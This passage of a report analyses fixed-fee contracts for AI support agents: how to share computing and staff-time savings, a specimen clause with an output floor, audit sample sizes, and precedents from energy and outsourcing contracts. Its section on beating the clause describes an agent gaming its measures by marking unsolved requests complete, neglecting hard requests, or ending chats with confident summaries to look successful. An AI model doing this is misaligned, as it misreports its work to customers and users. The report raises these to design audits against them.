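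Tasks are also not independent, although the calculations for 25 and 10,000 tasks assume they are. A faulty product can bring in hundreds of difficult requests in the same week. If changes in the mix of requests move the completion rate by a percentage point from month to month, the customer can't tell whether a drop of that size came from harder requests or a cut in computing, even with 10,000 tasks.

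Few customers could insist on such terms anyway. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the customer has enough bargaining power to set the payment rule, alone or with others. *Teaming Up with AI* predicts that if a handful of providers dominate the market, only customers with market power of their own will be able to negotiate payment by outcome.

The threat of leaving may help ordinary customers more, though these models don't include it as a cost to the provider. In the $5,000 contract, the provider makes $2,000 a month before any saving. With ten months left, losing the customer would cost it $20,000, so a cut that saves $600 in one month isn't worth making if it raises the chance of losing the customer by more than three percentage points. The threat works only if the customer measures quality well enough to notice the cut.

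## Who receives the time or money saved?

At Perpetual Guardian, an employee who finds a quicker way to do her job gets the free day. A customer that brings in an AI agent has two savings to consider, with no set rule for who keeps either. The first is the computing the provider no longer uses. In the $5,000 contract, using a fifth less computing saves the provider $600 a month while the fee stays the same, and the customer may negotiate a price cut of about $1,000 at renewal. The second is the staff time the customer no longer needs because the agent does the work.

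The staff time is worth far more. If an employee would have needed ten minutes for each of the 10,000 tasks, the agent frees about 1,670 hours a month, minus the time spent checking its work. The employer could cut nearly ten full-time jobs and save about $50,000 a month at $30 an hour, or keep everyone and take on more work. It could also give 48 people a free day each week on full pay. Unlike the human bargain, this would raise the cost of each unit of output, because the employer would pay the same wages plus $5,000 for the agent and get the same output. The agent could offset that increase if it also brought in business or prevented expensive mistakes.

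The price cut would do very little for staff, even if the employer passed on all of it. At $30 an hour, $1,000 a month buys 33 hours of cover, slightly less than one employee would need to take a day off each week.

### OpenAI's proposal for a 32-hour week

One provider has publicly suggested that employees should get the time. In a policy paper published in April 2026 and introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to run temporary trials of a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay that hold output and service levels constant", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Employers would then turn the reclaimed hours into a permanent shorter week, paid leave that staff can save up, or both. For someone who works 40 hours, the trial's terms match the 100-80-100 bargain.

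The paper doesn't bind anyone, including OpenAI, which calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for discussion. A government that paid employers to run the trials could attach conditions, but would have to write them itself.

OpenAI proposes measuring the effects of AI on work, wages and job quality in real time. According to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*, the measures would include unemployment rates and signs of job losses in particular regions or industries. If they passed set thresholds, governments would temporarily expand unemployment benefits or offer help such as wage insurance. These figures would help a government see where people were losing work, but not whether a firm in one of the trials had kept its output at 100%, which researchers in South Cambridgeshire needed 24 indicators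 to judge.

OpenAI itself committed to collecting feedback, holding discussions at a new workshop in Washington, and funding research on these and related ideas. None of these commitments gives employees a shorter week or customers a lower price. The funding consists of grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and closed the feedback inbox.

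Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw OpenAI's proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* was more favourable, arguing that OpenAI's paper deserved serious attention even though people were justified in suspecting that technology companies propose what suits them. The paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), itself warns that the economic gains may concentrate in a few firms like OpenAI.

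Three months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview reported by TechSpot that he did not expect AI to deliver the long-promised "four-hour workweek" across society. He argued that people always want more, judge themselves against others, and find new things to do when old work gets easier. He expects everyone to be busier than they had imagined and secretly happy about it.

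This doesn't quite contradict the paper. A 32-hour week is a much smaller change than a four-hour week, and if people fill freed time with new work by default, a government that wants shorter hours may well have to pay for them. But if Altman is right that people will be happier busy, it has less reason to pay.

Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, shares Altman's forecast but not his cheerfulness. He has studied the four-day week for seven years and thinks the evidence for it is strong, but expects companies to turn AI's efficiency gains into more output. The average American week fell only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 today, about a tenth, while the four-day-week bargain requires a cut of a fifth at once. In his 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, 45% thought they could easily finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions. Yet many were working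 more than 40 hours a week, so spare capacity does not necessarily shorten the working week.

Schawbel also cites Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG and says businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours. If output holds, though, the employer is paying the same wages for the same work. It gives up the extra output it could get by combining AI with a five-day week, which can be a serious loss if a competitor combines them.

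### How much time AI saves, and where it goes

Estimates of the time AI saves workers vary a lot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers at 100 companies. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 for the Bank of Korea. A third estimate comes from an early version of a Danish study that Fortune (2025) covered. The table applies each estimate to a 40-hour week and compares the result with the eight hours needed for a free day.

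| Survey | Average time saved by users | Hours in a 40-hour week | Share of a free day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40 to 60 minutes a day | 3.3 to 5.0 | 42% to 63% |
| Suh and Oh, Korea | 3.8% | 1.5 | 19% |
| Danish study, early version | 3% | 1.2 | 15% |

Workers estimated all these savings themselves, and OpenAI has an interest in a high number. The surveys also mostly describe people using chatbots. An agent that completes whole tasks could save much more, so the figures are probably a poor guide to how much time is available in late 2026. They are more useful for seeing what happens to the time saved.

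*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the later version of the Danish study, matched survey answers from 25,000 workers to official records of their hours and pay up to December 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers and software developers. People who used chatbots saw no measurable change in recorded hours or earnings compared with similar people who didn't, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of daily users and of those who reported large productivity gains.

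Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task that had become quicker, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. Reviewing its output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work. Even 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

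The Korean workers did something closer to the bargain. The time they saved was almost uncorrelated with changes in their output (a correlation of 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the savings mainly as leisure on the job. Those who saved more time were more satisfied, even after allowing for changes in output. An agreement with the employer could let them spend that time at home, where most would presumably enjoy it more.

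Two findings in the Korean survey make it hard to read as a success for the bargain. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, often because they weren't yet used to the tools. And the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which looks too small to account for all of a 3.8% cut in working time.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) links exposure to AI with longer working hours, using American time diaries from 2004 to 2023. It measures each occupation's exposure by comparing its tasks with AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT, weekly hours in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 relative to those at the 25th percentile. The increase was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring, leaving staff with little bargaining power, and where companies competed hard for buyers. Jiang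 and colleagues take the second result to suggest that consumers received much of the gain.

They explain this with the same kind of theory that customers can use when a provider's effort is hidden. AI can make an extra hour of work more productive and help an employer see how hard people are working. Both give the employer a reason to reward effort more strongly, and staff respond by working longer. Among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more after 2020 in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring.

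The Danish study is better evidence about the effect of using a chatbot because it identifies the people who used one, while Jiang and colleagues know only which occupations AI might affect. But the diaries in their study include work done at home in the evening, which official records of hours may miss. Chatbots could therefore have lengthened some people's days without changing the Danish figures.

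More recent surveys give different results for directors and workers. *AI has cut daily working time* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 43% of British directors told the software company monday.com that AI had shortened the working day. In Australia, Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) found that more than three-quarters of workers had no reduction in workload and one in eight were doing more unpaid overtime. Each result suits the organisation behind it, since monday.com sells AI tools and Unions NSW represents workers.

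Employers could also take the savings as job cuts. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' employment was falling in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that firms that bought AI systems for their whole business increased employment by 10% over the next two years, though growing firms may be more willing to buy such systems. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that the gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. On this evidence, employers have mostly used the time to get more done. Agents that can replace more of a job may change that, because they make both job cuts and shorter weeks more practical.

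### Why the supply contract doesn't reach employees

Under English and American law, a contract normally gives rights only to its parties. An outsider can enforce a term only in limited circumstances, mainly when the parties meant it to benefit her. A provider and a customer have little reason to write such a term for the customer's staff. The provider doesn't employ them and can't set their hours, and the customer would give up its freedom to use the saved time in other ways.

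Employees therefore need a separate agreement with their employer. This could be an opt-in policy like Perpetual Guardian's, a change to their employment contracts, or a collective agreement with a union. The employer then has obligations under two contracts whose terms may conflict. Suppose it has given 48 people a free day each week and the agent's completion rate falls by ten percentage points. Another 1,000 tasks a month return to staff, taking about 167 hours, or nearly five people's free days for the month. A service credit might pay for some of this work, but somebody still has to do it. The supply contract may also end or become more expensive while the promise to staff continues, so a cautious employer will want the right to withdraw the free day.

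Unions have started to bargain over AI, but having a say in how an employer uses it is different from getting a share of the savings. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement between the American health-care company and the Alliance of Health Care Unions that brings workers' views into decisions about AI. Staff could use that position to argue for shorter hours. In Ireland, the government wants to use a €5 billion public-sector pay agreement to drive digital change, according to The Irish Times' *Government wants to use pay deal to drive digital transformation* (2026). The agreement also provides for more flexible working through new rosters, some covering all seven days of the week. The time that technology saves could easily go into longer opening hours.

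A law could shorten employees' hours and protect their pay without their employers' agreement, but it can't guarantee that output will stay the same. Sataua (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano want a 32-hour week in the United States with no cut in weekly pay or benefits, made possible partly by AI.

France's experience suggests that a shorter week at full pay might keep most output, but not all of it. The country cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000 and preserved monthly pay. *France’s shorter working week raised productivity without adding jobs at firms* (Salvador, 2026) reports new estimates by Pauline Carry and four other economists that total hours at the affected firms fell by 6% and their value added fell by 1%. The economists also estimate that employment would have fallen by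 3.8% if the government had not cut payroll taxes. Taxpayers therefore paid for part of the employees' free time, much as they would if governments funded the trials that OpenAI proposes.

### Could the AI system receive anything?

A day off has no obvious equivalent for an AI system. If a model finishes a task with a fifth fewer tokens, the provider can use the time saved on its chips for another customer's request, and the model runs as much as before. Rest might instead mean letting the system refuse or stop certain work. Pay might mean money that somebody holds and spends on its behalf. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), proposing that some future AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. Their main argument is that this would make people safer, because a system that can gain from trading with people has more reason to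 cooperate with them.

The AI system itself could benefit from the time or money saved only if it has interests. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic chance some AI systems will soon matter morally, and that developers should prepare for it. Anthropic began a research programme on the question in 2025 and gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, disagrees and has called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous. Anyone who agrees with Long and Sebo would still have to find out what a model wants, and the model's own answers are weak evidence because its developer trained it how to answer.

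## What would a clause that can be checked contain?

The design closest to the human bargain was a fixed fee with an output floor. Sellers already know this kind of pricing. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* lists fixed fees, with credits if performance falls below a threshold, among the ways to price an agent. The difficulty is writing the floor so that the customer can tell when the provider has missed it.

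The clause below is this report's own illustration, and no provider offers it. It uses the earlier contract, in which the customer, an online shop, pays $5,000 a month for an agent that handles 10,000 support requests, and the provider hopes to save $600 a month on computing.

| Term | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Fee | The customer pays $5,000 a month for up to 10,000 covered requests and $0.50 for each further one. The provider keeps whatever it saves on computing. |
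| Tasks covered | All written requests about orders, deliveries, refunds and accounts. The customer's software labels each one easy or hard before the agent replies. A request that the agent refuses or passes to staff counts as a failure. |
| Baseline | The 12 months before negotiations began. The auditor scores a random 540 requests from that period. |
| Output floor | Volume: the agent completes at least 95% of covered requests without staff. Quality: it solves the user's problem in at least 90%, adjusted for the share of hard requests. |
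| Waiting period | A request counts as completed once 14 days pass without the user contacting the customer about the same matter through any channel. |
| Audits | Each quarter, after the waiting period, an auditor draws 253 covered requests at random from the whole quarter. The parties pick the auditor by lot from an agreed list, and the customer pays a fixed fee. A second auditor rechecks one request in five. |
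| Service credits | The customer deducts $3,000 from the next invoice if the quarter's sample shows quality significantly below the floor. If the whole year's sample does, the total for the year rises to $12,000. |
| Disputes | The auditor's score stands, and the customer keeps the credit, unless an independent expert decides otherwise. Neither side can add to the list of excused events after signing. |
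| Model updates | The provider gives notice of any change to the model or its reasoning effort. The floor stays the same, and the auditor reports results from before and after the change separately. |

The clause has no term on tokens, because the fee doesn't depend on them. It also assumes the customer stays for at least a year. A customer that could leave at any time would need something like the anytime contracts.

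At the baseline, the agent completes 95% of requests and solves 90%, so one request in 20 is marked complete without being solved. A volume floor alone would reward an agent for marking unsolved requests as complete instead of handing them over. The quality floor removes most of that gain, because a false completion that the auditor spots counts as a failure too.

Under current definitions of a resolution, silence counts as success after three days at most. Fourteen days is long enough to catch a refund that was due on Friday and never came. A provider paid per resolution would dislike the longer wait, but under a fixed fee it delays only the credits. However, the customer has to match phone calls and emails to earlier chats, for instance by order number.

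### How energy contracts handle a moving baseline

Energy performance contracts are an older version of the same deal. A contractor pays for new lighting, boilers or cooling equipment in somebody else's building, and the owner repays it out of the savings. In the American government's version, which can run for up to 25 years, the contractor guarantees the service as well as the savings, for instance light levels and room temperatures. Rockwell, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *M&V Guidelines*, the US energy department's rules for measuring the results, give the basic calculation:

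savings = baseline use − later use ± routine adjustments ± non-routine adjustments

Routine adjustments cover things everyone expects to vary, such as the weather or the number of meals a canteen serves. Non-routine adjustments cover changes to things the parties expected to stay fixed, such as the size of the building or the number of people in it. Rockwell and colleagues want the parties to list those fixed factors in advance, with a threshold that triggers an adjustment. For a support agent, a change in the mix of requests would call for a routine adjustment, and a new product line would call for a non-routine one.

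They also recommend looking at 12 to 36 months of past bills, and warn that nobody can measure the baseline once the old equipment is gone. But when a support agent's model is replaced, its transcripts remain, so an auditor can still score last year's work.

The Federal Energy Management Program's *Federal Energy Savings Performance Contract Project Performance Reports* put average savings from these contracts at 105% of the guaranteed amount, using figures from the contractors. *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2015), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked such figures for 20 projects and found overstated savings in 14. In the worst case nearly half of the reported savings did not exist, though some of the overstatements were negligible and the sample did not represent all projects.

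The contractors were mostly following the rules. At one site, the agency removed some of the equipment during a sewer upgrade and lost over $104,000 a year in savings, about 40% of the project's total. The contractor kept reporting the full amount because the agreed plan did not require it to subtract losses the agency caused. GAO also found that some officials had skipped their checks because they didn't know the checks were their job. A later audit, *PBS's $1.7 Billion Energy Savings Performance Contracts*, found that savings from two projects at the government's property service had not covered the payments.

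It is fair to excuse a contractor for equipment that somebody else removed, but the customer still needs to know about the loss. Under the specimen clause, the auditor should therefore report the raw success rate beside the adjusted one. The customer will then see how much the success rate falls if it lets its help pages go out of date.

Adjustments also make it easy to cheat. Phillips (2018), chair of the committee behind the main international protocol, warned in *M&V Focus Issue #2* that non-routine adjustments can turn a rise in energy bills into a reported saving, and that the person calculating them often works for the contractor. Phillips recommended defining the adjustments in advance, using conservative assumptions and bringing in a third party.

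### Easy requests and hard ones

Suppose the agent solves 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of requests are easy, it solves 88% overall (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). If the share of easy requests rises to 90%, it solves 91.5%, even though it has not improved at either kind.

With an unadjusted floor of 88%, that shift would let the provider fail 350 more requests a month without a breach. It could let success on easy requests slip from 95% to about 91%. The reverse shift would put an honest provider in breach. The floor therefore has to move with the mix:

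floor = 95% × share of easy requests + 60% × share of hard requests

The specimen's 90% corresponds to six easy requests for every hard one. Two categories are crude. A customer with good records could use more, but each category would then contain fewer audited cases.

### How many requests, and whose auditor?

To detect a fall in true success from p₀ to p₁, an auditor needs a sample of

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

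The 1.645 limits the chance of accusing an honest provider to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is 253, and the provider fails if the auditor finds fewer than 220 real successes in that sample. Like the tests on South Cambridgeshire District Council's 24 indicators, this test favours the provider when the evidence is unclear.

The number of cases needed to detect a fall depends far more on the size of the fall than on the size of the customer. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only 69 cases, while detecting a fall to 88% would take about 1,470. Pooling four quarters gives 1,012 cases, which is enough to detect a fall of two and a half points without reading any more cases.

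The 90% in the formula is an estimate from 540 baseline cases, accurate to within about 2.5 points either way, but the formula treats it as exact. The floor may therefore be slightly too generous or too strict from the start, and neither side can correct it later without reopening the contract.

The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which must hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had experts recheck a fifth of the visits. In the second year, they also paid these auditors a bonus for accuracy.

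Where plants paid the auditor, 73% of the readings for airborne particles fell just under the legal limit, but only 19% of the independent rechecks did. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so the auditors were more honest, though far from perfect. The plants also polluted less. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so nobody can say which had the most effect. The specimen clause copies most of these measures. It also doesn't let the customer alone choose the auditor, because the customer collects the credits and the auditor might find failures to please them.

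A second experiment in Gujarat more than doubled the number of government inspections. Plants received more citations, but heavy penalties did not rise significantly and pollution did not fall measurably. An audit probably needs an automatic consequence to change what a provider does.

### Service-level agreements and their penalties

Outsourcing contracts have long used service-level agreements, which set targets for a supplier and cut its fee when it misses them. The National Audit Office's *The Home Office's management of its contract with G4S* (2019) describes one with the same kind of fee as the specimen clause. The British government paid the security company G4S about £13 million a year to run Brook House, an immigration removal centre, with deductions for failures on 30 measures. G4S reported its own failures, and until 2018 only one junior official checked those reports on site,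 as part of a wider job.

Deductions came to less than 1.5% of the fee. Then in 2017 a BBC documentary showed staff abusing detainees. Neither verbal abuse nor inappropriate force counted as a failure under the contract, and the government could charge only £2,768 after reviewing 84 incidents in the footage.

A random sample of whole conversations leaves fewer such gaps than a list of measures, because the auditor can ask broadly whether the agent treated the user properly. But it can easily miss rare harms. If the agent revealed one user's address to another in one of every 1,000 conversations, or about ten times a month, a quarterly sample of 253 would have only a 22% chance of including such a case. The customer therefore also needs a contract that requires serious incidents to be reported to it, and its own complaints line.

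In 2015 Capita took over administrative services for family doctors, dentists and opticians under a seven-year, £330 million contract with NHS England. The National Audit Office found in *NHS England's management of the primary care support services contract with Capita* (2018) that 23 of 78 key activities had no performance measure, including 13 that could affect patients' safety. In February 2018 Capita met 32 of 45 indicators, but it reported meeting 41 after setting aside factors it considered outside its control.

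More than two years into the contract, the parties still disagreed about how to calculate 11 measures, and NHS England had applied no penalties since May 2017. The disagreement surfaced only when Capita's own figures stopped triggering the maximum penalty. The specimen clause therefore fixes the list of excuses at signing and lets the customer hold the money during a dispute, so the provider also loses time when the parties argue about the formula.

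Worked examples also help. *Call Off Schedule 14 Performance Levels*, a British government template, attaches the calculation to the contract as a spreadsheet. It also includes a holiday period in which the supplier reports its results but owes no credits, which would suit a newly installed agent. Durr suggested to TechTarget that buyers run four real cases through the terms before signing, including one that the agent diagnoses and then hands over.

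The size of the credit should depend on how much the provider can save by cutting computing. Suppose a cut lowers quality from 90% to 85% and saves the provider $1,800 a quarter. If the cut also raises the chance of a credit from 5% to 80%, any credit above $2,400 (1,800/0.75) makes it unprofitable. The specimen's $3,000 credit is a fifth of the quarter's fee and, unlike Cognition's credits, is deducted from an invoice.

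This deters the provider without compensating the customer. A five-point fall means 500 more failures a month. If each takes ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, they cost the customer $7,500 a quarter. Full compensation would take half the fee, which few providers would accept. Capita's penalties were capped at £480,000 a month, about 12% of its average fee, and it paid that maximum for ten months running. In those months, further failures did not increase the penalty, while cutting staff reduced Capita's losses.

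The clause should leave the provider free to update the model but hold it to the same floor afterwards, as the specimen does. A page from Anthropic quotes an Intercom scientist, who says that the company tests "every change, from minor tweaks to major updates" against its own baseline. That is promotional, and an average over many customers can improve while one shop's results get worse. But to compare an old and a new version properly on its own requests, the customer would need 540 audited cases of each, at a cost of about $5,400. That is more than a month's fee, and updates may happen several times a year. A right to return to the old model would be useful, but the provider can't promise one if the model's developer withdraws it.

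### Trying to beat the clause

The easiest way for a provider to cut work is to refuse hard requests. If 80% of requests were easy and the contract counted only the requests the agent attempted, refusing half of the hard ones could raise the success rate from 88% to 91%. The specimen clause counts a refusal as a failure, so refusing every hard request would lower the rate to 76%, and the customer would notice at once.

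Neglecting hard requests works better for the provider than refusing them. With six easy requests for every hard one, the provider could raise success on easy requests from 95% to 98%, let success on hard ones fall from 60% to 42%, and still average 90%. Call centres have behaved in much this way. In *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, Milner and Olsen began with a centre that gave its contract customers priority only in quiet hours, when priority mattered least. They showed that this was rational, because the contracts set a target for the percentage of calls answered within a time limit. WashU's *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005) adds that such customers can end up with worse service than if they had signed no contract. In *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements*, Baron and Milner (2009) examined agreements that measure service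 over short periods, such as a rush hour.

The equivalent for an agent is a separate floor for hard requests. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the auditor needs 151 hard cases. A quarterly sample contains about 36, but a year's samples contain about 145, which is nearly enough, so an annual test costs almost nothing extra. A quarterly test would add about $690 each time, including rechecks. The specimen clause should therefore have a second floor, tested yearly, though a provider could still neglect hard requests for some months before anyone could prove it.

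The labels also need protection. If the provider relabeled 5% of requests from easy to hard, the floor would drop by 1.75 points. The customer's software therefore applies each label before the agent replies, and the auditor can check the labels while reading the sample.

Improving only the audited work has a well-documented precedent in air-quality monitoring. Many American monitors run only every sixth day, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors held 1.6% fewer particles on monitored days than on other days, and over 7% fewer in counties close to the legal limit. Sites with daily monitoring had no such gap, but daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

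A customer can get the benefit of monitoring an AI agent daily by storing every transcript and drawing a sample after the conversations have ended, so the provider can't know in advance which ones will be checked. The provider can still make every conversation look more successful than it was, for instance by training the agent to end on a confident summary. To catch this, the auditor can check a refund in the payment records, but has to call the user about a complaint.

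Under this clause, a provider that raises quality only during the baseline period hurts itself, because a better baseline means a higher floor. It would gain by doing worse during that period to get a low floor, which the clause prevents by using a year that ended before anyone mentioned a contract. A new customer has no such year. If it sets the floor in advance and uses a trial to decide whether to sign, the provider can run its best model during the trial and a cheaper one afterwards. A guarantee limited to the first 90 days, like Intercom's refund, doesn't deter this. Regular audits deter the provider from letting quality fall below the floor, but the customer still loses any quality above it.

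Small cuts are the hardest to stop. One quarter's sample would detect a fall from 90% to 88% less than a third of the time. The year's pooled sample would detect it about two times in three, so the $12,000 credit would cost the provider about $8,000 on average, just more than the $7,200 it saves in a year. The provider would still profit from a fall to 89%. That fall would save it $600 a month and cost the customer $500 a month in staff time, so the two sides together would gain $100 a month, at the customer's expense.

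### When checking costs more than the saving

In the first year, the auditors would read 540 baseline cases and four quarterly samples with rechecks, a total of about 1,756 readings. At $5 each, the readings would cost $8,780, more than the $7,200 the provider would save. With the baseline cost spread over three years, the saving would narrowly cover the checks. Rockwell and colleagues put the annual cost of measurement in energy contracts at 1.5% to 3% of guaranteed savings. Three per cent of the provider's $7,200 saving is $216, enough for 43 readings.

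The table shows how large a customer must be for the first year's saving to cover the same number of checks. The costs per check and the savings are assumptions that put a lawyer at $200 an hour and computing at $10 per contract review.

| Task | Cost of checking one case | Computing saved per case | Cases a month needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status, checked automatically against the order system | Close to zero | $0.06 | Very few |
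| Refund request, ten minutes | $5 | $0.06 | 12,200 |
| Complaint, 30 minutes with a call to the user | $15 | $0.06 | 36,600 |
| Contract review, three hours of a lawyer's time | $600 | $2.00 | 43,900 |

Large retailers and banks could meet the thresholds for refunds and perhaps complaints. Hardly any organisation has 43,900 contracts a month to review, so for that kind of work the checks will nearly always cost more than the computing they protect. Code is an exception among expensive tasks, because the customer's engineers usually review it anyway before merging it.

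A customer may still want the audits when they cost more than the saving. An undetected five-point fall in quality would cost this customer $30,000 a year, whatever caused it, so paying $8,780 to find out may be reasonable. But the customer would then be buying protection against bad service in general, which it would need just as much if the provider had never promised to use less computing.
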